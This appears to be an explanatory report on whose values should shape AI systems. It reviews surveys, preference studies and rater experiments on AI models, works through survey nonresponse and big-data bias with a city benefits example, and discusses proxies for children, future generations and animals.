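| How people gave their fears | Rated their worry about 20 listed harms | Described ways AI could develop against their values |
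| Most common fear | Job loss (64%) | Unreliability (27%) |

Differences in method may help explain why the public appears to want cures for cancer while Claude users appear to want to do better at work. The interview question asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer. Claude also assigned each interviewee only one main hope, and it put curing diseases in the same category as ending poverty and dealing with climate change. The fears are also hard to compare, because the survey counted people as worried if they were at least somewhat worried about a listed harm, whereas interviewees had to think of the harm themselves.

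The numbers roughly show how much the questions matter. About 25% of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern. In the Public Record, the figure was 54% even among daily users at work, the less worried group. Most people in both groups are probably Americans who use AI often, yet the figures differ by nearly 30 points, much more than the 16-point gap between users and non-users within the survey. Claude users may differ from users of other AI products, but the way Anthropic asked probably explains most of the difference.

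The participants were Claude users who chose to take part, so the interviews are a poor way to estimate what percentage of the public holds a view, however many people were interviewed. They are better for finding out what people mean. For example, some interviewees began by asking for help with email, then said they wanted more time with their families when Claude asked why. About 12% complained that AI is too restricted, a concern that someone listing AI's harms could easily miss.

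The interviews also show that the same person can be both optimistic and pessimistic about AI. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. An organiser who recruited separate panels of enthusiasts and critics might not know which panel suits someone who holds both views.

### Which model people prefer

Some studies ask people to compare AI models instead of ranking values. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall among the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

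In some cases, which model ranked first depended on who was asked. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's model came first among older people.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age gap may reflect what people talked about and not what they like in an answer. (All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and supplied the participants. It has a commercial interest in showing that varied samples matter.)

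When people judged which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose the better model overall. In most conversations, people asked for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which probably gave the models few chances to behave badly. More varied participants wouldn't have solved this problem. Petrova and colleagues suggest using situations that reveal these qualities.

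*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred safer versions of AI answers. But the study had only 57 participants, so it is weak evidence that groups agree. Speakers of South Asian languages were about half as likely as native English speakers to prefer the safer answers, and even this difference was not significant.

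### Drawing different samples from the same data

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated what would happen if one group made a decision for everyone, which a survey of group differences doesn't show. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 AI models and score the answers. Participants usually saw answers from four models at the start of each conversation.

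The simulation had three steps:

1. Draw a group at random from the participants in a US sample designed to match the census.
2. Find the model with the highest average score from that group.
3. Suppose that everyone has to use this model, and see how the whole US sample and particular groups within it had scored it.

Kirk and colleagues repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. They also tried groups of 100 men, 100 white people, and 100 people aged 45 or over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also tended to make worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from the full sample.

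Surprisingly, groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three quarters of the population is white. White people give model A an average of 72 points and model B 68, while everyone else gives A 64 and B 68. Model A wins overall, by 70 to 68. The average gap is four points among white people but only two in the whole population, so a representative group is more likely to pick B by chance. If the gap varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 points, a group of 100 white people will score A higher about 98% of the time, and a representative group of 100 about 84% of the time. An organiser who looked only at the overall average would therefore prefer the all-white group, even though it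 usually picks the model that everyone else likes less.

No sample could have found a model that suited everyone. Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on screen, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues also found regional differences. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But the data included only 60 people from Asia and 118 from Africa. Even random groups of 100 produced very unstable rankings among the top ten models, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

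The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. One model did well on controversial subjects and badly in ordinary conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, so an apparent difference between age groups could be due to topic. But topic doesn't explain everything, because people with different backgrounds still preferred different answers when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

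### What people ask for in their own words

Before the conversations, each PRISM participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%.

People who asked for the truth meant different things by it. Some wanted claims that most experts accept, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. A model that always followed expert opinion would satisfy only some of them.

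People openly disagreed about other values. Of the 229 participants who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. The opponents made up only 5% of all participants, so a designer who interviewed 12 randomly chosen participants would have a 54% chance of hearing from none of them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for AI that is helpful, friendly or caring. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because they tested many combinations without predicting the results, and some differences will appear by chance. Two people who sorted the same answers by value also agreed only moderately. Even if the differences are real,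 each group includes many people who asked for truthfulness and many who didn't.

The way people gave their answers again seems to matter more than who they were. Only 2% of PRISM participants asked for privacy in their own words, but more than 60% of the public sample in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues chose it from a list. The questions weren't identical, but the gap of about 60 points is far larger than any of the group differences above. People may leave out a value because they take it for granted, so if few claimants bring up privacy, the city shouldn't conclude that they don't care about it.

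### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between people's answers disappear when a company trains a model, which would make those differences matter less. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an AI model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers from a shared pool on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men tended to find the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives tended to find them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants tended to find them more emotionally aware than white participants did.

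The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They also varied the rating scale and how they handled disagreement. Another AI model scored the results on a scale where 0.05 equals five percentage points.

| Comparison | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
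| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity | −0.203 |

The choice of raters had a small but measurable effect. For toxicity, it mattered less than the method of handling disagreement between them. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as using women's ratings instead of men's. If two people find an answer harmless and one finds it toxic, a majority vote discards the toxic rating. A company that recruits a varied group of raters could therefore lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

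Part of the largest effect may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the models trained only on unanimous ratings had much less data. The amount of data probably doesn't explain why majority voting did badly, because averaging also leaves a single rating for each answer, yet it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating.

Members of the same group often disagreed too. Their agreement on toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model trained on women's ratings therefore doesn't represent a single female view.

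This experiment supports a stronger causal claim than the surveys do. Ali and colleagues controlled which ratings each model learned from, so they can attribute the differences between models to the ratings. They can't conclude that being liberal or Black caused someone to rate a certain way, because the groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or education.

A higher score for emotional awareness also doesn't prove that a model is better. The AI model that gave the scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may match liberals' idea of emotional awareness more closely than conservatives'. If so, a model trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Men and women may also disagree more about answers on some subjects, such as gender, than on others, such as cooking.

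### When the choice of participants matters

A difference between groups does not always change a decision. Suppose a company acts on every fear shared by a majority of the people it asks. In the Public Record, people who use AI daily at work are 16 points less likely to worry about job loss than people who don't use AI at all, but more than half of each group worries about it, so the company would act on it whichever group it asked. Dependency worries 62% of people who never use AI at work but only 46% of daily users at work, so the company would not act on it if it asked only the daily users.

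The same reasoning applies to choices between values. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, almost any sample would have put safety ahead of autonomy, because all three groups did. But the public was so evenly balanced between fairness and performance that a slightly different sample could have reversed their order. Large variation within groups doesn't remove this risk. The city may learn little about someone's opinions from knowing that they claim housing benefit, but a ten-point difference between claimants and other adults could still decide a close vote.

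Selection also tends to matter more for specific questions than for general ones. Almost any panel in the city would probably agree that fraud checks should be accurate and fair. Panels would probably differ more on whether the city should keep paying rent during a check, because some people could lose their homes if it stopped and others would pay for the mistakes if it continued. If the city has money for only one carefully recruited sample, it should use that sample for questions like this.

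The studies probably underestimate how much selection can matter, because most of their participants came from similar sources. Petrova and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues and Ali and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, and even the Public Record covers only people who use the internet. The liberals and conservatives in these studies disagree about politics, but all of them could take part online. A five-point difference between them is very little evidence of how much either group differs from the city's 5,000 claimants who know little of the main language.

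## Estimating the error when a group is missing

Suppose the city surveys its adults about the fraud checks, but no claimants answer. One question is whether a staff member should explain each decision to the person it affects. In fact, 90% of claimants and 40% of other adults want this. The city knows only the second figure, but it can still work out how wrong its result could be.

### Share times difference

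Let *w* be the missing group's share of the population, *a* the average answer among everyone else and *m* the average answer the missing group would have given. The true average is (1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*, but the city reports *a*. The error is therefore

*a* − [(1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*] = *w*(*a* − *m*),

which is the missing group's share times the difference between those the city asked and those it missed. Claimants are 8% of adults, so the true figure is 0.92 × 40% + 0.08 × 90% = 44%. The city reports 40%, an error of 0.08 × (40 − 90) = −4 points.

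Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive the same formula for people who don't respond to a survey. They illustrate it with invented figures for spending on clothes, in which respondents spend an average of $201 every three months.

| Share who don't respond | Their average spending | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $228 | $202 | −$1.35 |
| 5% | $501 | $216 | −$15.00 |
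| 40% | $228 | $212 | −$10.80 |
| 40% | $501 | $321 | −$120.00 |

Missing 5% of people can cause a larger error than missing 40% if the 5% differ enough from everyone else. The response rate alone is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, though a high rate limits how large the error can be.

The error in a percentage can't exceed the missing group's share of the population. The 5,000 claimants who know little of the main language are 1% of adults, so leaving them out changes a citywide percentage by at most one point, even if all of them want something that nobody else wants. A survey can therefore look very accurate without including any of them.

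Nonresponse can also bias comparisons between groups. Suppose that among both recent and long-term claimants, people who respond trust the city 10 points more than people who don't. If half of each group responds, the average for each group is 5 points too high and the gap between them is correct. But if 95% of recent claimants and 50% of long-term claimants respond, the average for recent claimants is only half a point too high, and the gap is wrong by 4.5 points. Groves and Couper warn that analysts often hope such errors will cancel.

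### Putting a range on the result

The city doesn't know *m*, but *m* must lie between 0% and 100%. If no claimants want an explanation, the citywide figure is 0.92 × 40% = 36.8%. If all of them do, it is 44.8%. The range is 8 points wide because the missing group's share is 8%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend reporting the midpoint of such a range because this minimizes the largest possible error. For the city, that would be 40.8%, give or take 4 points, with a wider margin to allow for sampling error if the city surveyed only a sample of the other adults.

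The city can narrow the range by making an assumption about claimants.

| Assumption | Citywide figure |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% to 44.8% |
| At least half of claimants want an explanation | 40.8% to 44.8% |
| Claimants are within 20 points of other adults | 38.4% to 41.6% |
| Claimants are the same as other adults | 40% |

The last two assumptions are false here, though they sound reasonable, and both exclude the true figure of 44%. Reporting 40% without comment amounts to making the last assumption.

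These ranges also depend on the 40% figure for other adults being correct. If the city invited everyone and only 3.6% of the other adults finished the survey, as in the earlier recruitment example, the range without assumptions would run from about 1% to 98%.

Election polls have this problem. In summer 2024 *The New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculate what happens to this result under different assumptions about the people who didn't answer. (Their margin combines bias and chance and isn't a 95% margin, but the difference is small beside the gaps between the results.)

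| Assumption about voters who didn't answer | Estimate for Trump |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% preferred Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Their support for Trump was 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

Polling millions of people at the same response rate would leave the 49.3 unchanged. Real polls almost never miss by that much, so pollsters must know something about the people who don't answer. But this knowledge comes from outside the poll, and readers can't judge the result unless pollsters say what it is.

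### How the decision rule changes the damage

Whether an error of 4 points matters depends on how the city turns answers into a decision. The table compares three rules, assuming that no group other than claimants has a majority in favour of explanations.

| The city requires explanations if... | With claimants | Without claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults want them | No (44%) | No (40%) |
| Most adults want them, counting each claimant ten times because they have more at stake | Yes (63%) | No (40%) |
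| Most members of any affected group want them | Yes (90% of claimants) | No |

Under simple majority rule, leaving out the claimants who know little of the main language makes no difference in this case. As in the citywide vote, they could change the outcome only if other adults were almost evenly split, with between about 49.5% and 50.5% wanting explanations. A city that always follows the majority therefore has little practical reason to find a small group, though it may have moral reasons.

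The third rule would protect any value that most members of an affected group hold, whatever the group's size, so leaving out 5,000 people can change the decision as easily as leaving out 40,000. The city should therefore choose its rule before deciding how much to spend on reaching each group. It should also record a group with no answers as "unknown", because counting a blank as a "no" would deny that group the protection the rule is meant to provide.

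### Values that never reach the list

In the example so far, the city has asked the right question. But suppose claimants who know little of the main language want letters in a language they can read. If nobody at the planning workshop suggests this, the questionnaire won't mention it, and the survey won't produce even an inaccurate percentage for it.

Weighting can't recover this value, because weights only multiply the answers people gave, and nobody mentioned it. The city can't calculate a range either, because it doesn't know there is anything to estimate.

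A value can also be listed in the wrong form. Officials might ask whether the city should store data securely and call this privacy, when claimants are more worried about neighbours finding out that they receive benefits. The survey would then accurately measure support for secure storage but miss the privacy concern that matters more to claimants.

One person may be enough to add a missing value to the list, whereas correcting a percentage takes many. Once a claimant has mentioned the letters, the city can ask everyone about them. Interviewing a dozen claimants before writing the questionnaire would therefore be better than adding a dozen to the survey afterwards. Designers can also find some missing values by reasoning about what the system does.

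### Why a very large sample can mislead

It's easy to notice that a group is missing if none of its members answer. It's harder if every group takes part but people with one opinion are slightly more likely to answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*.

- *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people answer and what they think. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.
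- *f* is the share of the population that answers. The middle term shrinks to zero as *f* approaches 1, because a survey of everyone leaves nobody out.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. If everyone agreed, it would be zero and any one person's answer would be enough.

Suppose 50,000 of the city's 500,000 adults fill in an online form, and the correlation between volunteering and wanting an explanation is 0.02. Then *f* is 0.1 and the middle term is √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 3. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion fairly evenly, *σ* is about 0.5. The error is 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

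A correlation of only 0.02 between wanting an explanation and filling in the form is enough for the form to show 47% in favour when the true figure is 44%. In this case, the correlation means that 10.7% of the people who want an explanation fill in the form, compared with 9.5% of those who don't.

The formula is another way of writing share times difference. The missing group is now the 90% of adults who didn't volunteer. Their average differs from the volunteers' by 3.3 points, so the error is about 3 points (0.9 × 3.3).

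To find out how much the 50,000 answers are worth, we can ask how large a random sample would have the same typical error. That number is approximately

*f* ÷ ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²) = 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0004) ≈ 278.

But a city that used the usual formula for 50,000 random answers would report 47% with a margin of error of only 0.4 points, and it would be wrong by about seven times that margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

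His real-world example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimates very roughly that polls in the last weeks of the campaign covered up to 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. By comparing a large election survey with the actual results, he found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled voters.

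Meng also shows that if the correlation stays the same, the error grows relative to that of a random sample as the population gets larger. With 50,000 volunteers from a country of 50 million, a correlation of 0.02 would produce an error of about 32 points. But the correlation might not stay the same. If people who want an explanation were about 13% more likely than others to volunteer nationally, as they are in the city, the error would be 3 points in both places. The formula describes an error exactly, but predicting one with it requires evidence about who volunteers.

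That evidence has to come from outside the survey, because everyone in the survey answered. A small survey also isn't always better. Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% random sample in which 60% of people respond. The larger dataset gives the better average unless its correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the smaller sample's.

Meng's formula applies to averages, so it doesn't directly cover a city that wants to protect whichever group is worst off. He says that defining a similar measure for a maximum or minimum is an open problem.

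### Surveys of vaccination in the United States

Researchers can rarely check a survey against the truth, but they could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because the US government was counting doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the official count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

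| Survey | Answers | Whom it could invite | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | Members of a panel recruited through random postal addresses | 4.2 points |

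The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Census survey's margin missed it almost every time. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers estimated the national rate less accurately than 10 random answers would have. The official count may also have been wrong, but if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still be between 14 and 20 points.

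Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither, though these members made up only about 1% of the final sample. The Facebook survey could not reach such people. Even after weighting, it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated.

In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agree that their Facebook survey overestimated vaccination. But they say they designed it to detect changes and compare places, which is possible if the bias stays roughly constant. By early May, its ranking of the states agreed well with the official one (a correlation of 0.8). They calculate that matching this performance that summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, not 10.

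They also point out that some people may say they are vaccinated when they aren't. Meng's correlation includes both this error and the effect of who answered, so some of the 17 points might remain even in a perfectly representative sample.

Reinhart and Tibshirani are right about the rankings. In the final version of their study, Bradley and colleagues also report much better agreement in May than in March. The defence is weaker for changes over time, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The city could probably use a large volunteer survey to learn which districts have the most complaints about late payments, but not what percentage of claimants have been paid late.

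The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the same Facebook-based project overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, compared with 14 for a much smaller designed survey. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official rates for people aged 18 to 59. Half were wrong by 9.8 points or more, and most overestimated.

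### What weighting can repair

Groves and Couper use an invented survey of 1,000 people who have left a welfare programme to show what weighting can achieve. Respondents report how many months they have been unemployed, and the researchers know which kinds of benefit each person received, including those who don't respond.

| Benefits received | People | Response rate | Months unemployed, respondents | Months unemployed, others |
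|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistance only | 50 | 95% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| General assistance and food stamps | 300 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General assistance and disability or old-age income | 300 | 90% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| General assistance and other benefits | 350 | 50% | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The average among respondents is 3.2 months, which is too low because the people unemployed longest were the least likely to respond. Weighting each category to its true share raises the average to 3.96 months, close to the true 3.97.

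This works because respondents and nonrespondents in each category are almost the same. Suppose instead that the nonrespondents in the last category had been unemployed for 12 months. The true average would be 4.63, but the weighted average would still be 3.96 because it uses only respondents' answers, and no one could detect the error from the survey alone.

Weighting therefore needs the assumption that statisticians call "missing at random", as the corrected lottery for panels does. The characteristic used for weighting must also be related both to who responds and to what they say, so weighting the city's survey by eye colour would not reduce its error.

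The vaccination surveys show how hard it is to meet these conditions. Weighting by education and race would probably have reduced the Facebook survey's error, but the Census survey used both in its weights and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance, which neither survey used in its weights, may explain part of the remaining error.

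Weighting can make an error larger. Meng shows that uneven weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation between whether people respond and what they think. Dominitz and Manski add that if researchers know nothing about the opinions of people who didn't respond, no weighting scheme can narrow the range of possible results.

### Checking a survey for missing opinions

The city can start with its own records of which claimants it has already investigated for fraud. If 25% of all claimants have been investigated but only 10% of survey respondents have, the survey underrepresents them. The city can then weight the responses by whether the respondent has been investigated or, better, recruit more claimants who have.

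Another standard check, listed in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, is to compare early and late responders. Suppose 38% of people who answer the first letter want an explanation, 42% of those who answer after one reminder and 46% of those who answer after two. People who never answer may want one even more. But this is only a hint, because late responders may just be busy and differ from people who never answer. The comparison also won't show what claimants think if they can't read the letter, because the reminders are copies of it.

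A random follow-up of people who didn't respond, like the phone calls to check claimants' trust in the city, is more informative. A small follow-up can be enough when the error is large. In the clothing example, Groves and Couper calculate that a follow-up of 7 nonrespondents could detect the $120 error, while detecting the $1.35 error would take more than 20,000.

Surveying 50 claimants would be enough to improve the citywide figure greatly. If the city selects 50 at random, all of them answer and 45 want an explanation, the figure for claimants is 90%, give or take about 8 points. Since claimants are only 8% of adults, the citywide range shrinks from 36.8–44.8% to about 43.3–44.7%.

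The result is much weaker if the city has to call 100 claimants to get those 50 answers. Leaving chance aside, between 45% and 95% of claimants could then want an explanation, depending on the views of the 50 who didn't answer. The city could not be sure that most claimants want one, as the rule that protects each group requires. If 90% of those who answered were still in favour, at least 56 of the 100 would have to answer before the city could be sure without assuming anything about the rest.

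The city should publish the range with its results and state the assumptions behind it. Before any follow-up, it could write: "Of adults who don't claim housing benefit, 40% want a member of staff to explain each decision. No claimants answered, so the figure for all adults is between 36.8% and 44.8%, and we don't know whether most claimants want this."

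## Representing people who cannot take part

Even perfect recruitment wouldn't get everyone to answer the city's questionnaire. A claimant's two-year-old could lose a home but can't fill in a form, a claimant with advanced dementia may not understand what a fraud check is, and people who will need housing benefit in 2060 may not have been born. Other AI systems affect animals. If any of them should be consulted, a proxy has to answer for them. The proxy may be a relative, an organisation or, more recently, a language model.

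### Whether they count

Baum separates standing (whose values count) from measurement (how to learn what those values are), so someone's values may count even if they are hard to learn. For example, a baby may have standing even though nobody can interview the baby.

Democracies usually deny children the vote because they are considered unable to make reasoned judgements about candidates. Baum argues that leaving out people under 15, about a quarter of humanity, may be unfair and could bias a system's values. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which might matter for a chatbot. But he thinks the exclusion may do little harm if parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success.

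The argument from capacity would also exclude many adults with severe cognitive impairment, who may have nobody like a parent to speak for them. But the argument is about voting, and choosing between candidates takes more judgement than saying that you are afraid of losing your bedroom. Someone who cannot vote for this reason may still be able to express that fear.

The case against counting future people is that a democracy belongs to its present members. Baum quotes Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only their preferences. On this view, future people matter only as much as living people care about them. Baum worries that living people discount the future. At a rate of 3% a year, harm to 100 people a century from now counts the same as harm to about five people today. He concludes that future generations will probably get little consideration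 unless designers give them standing from the start.

The number of future people makes representing them more important but also raises a practical objection. If 100 billion people live over the next thousand years and each gets one vote, their proxies will outvote the eight billion people alive today by more than twelve to one. Designers could avoid this by giving the proxies a fixed share of the votes, or a right to be heard and answered.

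Baum gives the example of a robot that manages livestock. If it learns its values only from farm managers, it might treat animals worse than a farmhand with some empathy would. If it also learns from the animals, it might reduce cruelty without reducing the food supply, but it might also reduce the supply or even conclude that it should free them. Critics can add that it's unclear which animals are sentient. Designers can observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they don't know what it is like to be a cow, so giving the cow standing gives power to whoever interprets its values. Laws against cruelty could protect the cow without counting its values, much as Saunders proposes for outsiders.

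### Four kinds of human proxy

| Proxy | What qualifies it | How its own interests intrude | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or guardian | Knows the person from daily life | May want more safety, or less trouble, than the person does | Compare similar proxies' answers with those of people who can speak for themselves |
| Advocacy organisation | Has heard from many members of the group | Needs supporters and donors, and may favour views that suit its campaigns | Ask how it learned the group's views and which members disagreed |
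| Appointed trustee | Has a formal duty to the absent party and time to study the question | May want to please whoever appointed them | Publish their reasons and let an independent body dismiss them |
| Participant told to argue for an absent party | Has only the instruction and a briefing | May choose arguments that also suit them | Give several people the same role separately and compare what they say |

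### How well relatives predict

Some of the best evidence on proxies comes from medicine, where relatives often decide for patients who can't. Researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient who can still answer, ask which treatments the patient would want, and separately ask the relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and proxies chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law. For scenarios that involve cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

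Even these figures can overstate how well proxies know what someone would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and proxies who were asked about hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, patients could choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and proxies predicted the choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

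Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Patients and proxies each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of cases. Kappa is then

(0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

only a little better than chance, which would give 0. In another scenario it was −0.02. A proxy can therefore be right very often and still be useless for finding the people who disagree with the majority.

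Proxies make some errors because they can't entirely set aside their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found this among people who believed they should follow their partner's wishes, and suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors. Other proxies focus more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, as 78% did in a study of mainly white, educated American women. The city should therefore ask a claimant's daughter separately what her father would say and what she thinks is best for him.

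The evidence is mixed on whether earlier discussions help proxies predict what a patient would want. In one experiment, proxies who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than proxies who hadn't. But the large review found no significant improvement from earlier discussions of treatment. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem mainly to make proxies less likely to answer "I don't know", and greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

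Professionals may be no better than relatives at knowing what a patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' expressed preferences 30.2% of the time. All this evidence concerns medical treatment, mostly at the end of life, and relatives may be better or worse at predicting someone's views on other subjects, such as a late rent payment.

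### Asking children about AI

Many children can answer for themselves. *Smart tech, safe choices* (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026) reports a poll of 2,018 British children aged 8 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children that age. Among the children, 54% used AI to help with homework, but only 31% of the parents thought their child did. The samples came from different families, so the poll can't show how many parents were wrong about their own child, but the 23-point gap is far too large to be chance.

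Parents' and children's answers were closer on fears, with 65% of parents worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of their child and 60% of children worried about such pictures of themselves. But 14% of children used AI to talk about things they felt they couldn't discuss with anyone else, and parents are unlikely to be good proxies on those topics.

Children also raised AI without prompting in all seven countries where UNICEF asked 10- to 17-year-olds about their best interests online, according to *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025).

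Younger children need more preparation. Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) is based on a project with 140 Scottish children that ran from 2022 to 2025. Most of the work was with 116 children aged 8 to 12 in four school classes. The organisers found the subject so complicated that they spent more time explaining it than they had planned. Each class then spent a day with a local organisation that was working with AI and another day making art about AI with a local artist. Three children from each class combined the results into 12 demands, including that companies shouldn't train AI on children's data without asking the children, and that schools should consider whether AI understands neurodivergent children. This process is slow and expensive, but it gave the children a much better chance to form an opinion than a questionnaire would have.

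5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries, which several advocacy and public bodies ran together. Thirteen young people from two of the organisations' advisory boards helped to shape the questions, interpret the answers and develop the recommendations, while the organisations helped with drafting. The report discloses these roles and prints the answers, so readers can check an advocacy organisation's recommendations against what children said. For example, 52% of the children wanted stronger laws, which is also the first recommendation. But 17% liked AI because it helped them feel supported or heard, which readers might not guess from recommendations that stress human support.

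The survey is a limited measure of what children value. Every question was multiple choice to protect children's privacy, so a child couldn't explain a worry that wasn't listed. The children also volunteered, so they may not be typical.

None of these projects consulted children under eight. To represent the two-year-old in the city, officials could ask parents, as well as older children who remember moving house after a payment stopped.

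### Organisations, trustees and people playing a part

An organisation that speaks for a group may consist mostly of people who don belong to that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) describe an example in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*: carers and relatives of autistic people have called for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma got less attention. The carers may have meant well, but a treatment that makes someone easier to care for also benefits the carer. The city should ask who runs an organisation before accepting it as a representative of disabled claimants.

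Baum mentions proposals to give future generations representatives in today's democracies. Nobody can test how accurately such a trustee speaks for people who don't exist yet. Formal appointment doesn't seem to make medical proxies more accurate, so it probably wouldn't give a trustee special insight either. But it would give the trustee a duty and let others hold them responsible. A trustee for future claimants could, for instance, have to explain in public why the city should or shouldn't keep today's fraud records for 40 years.

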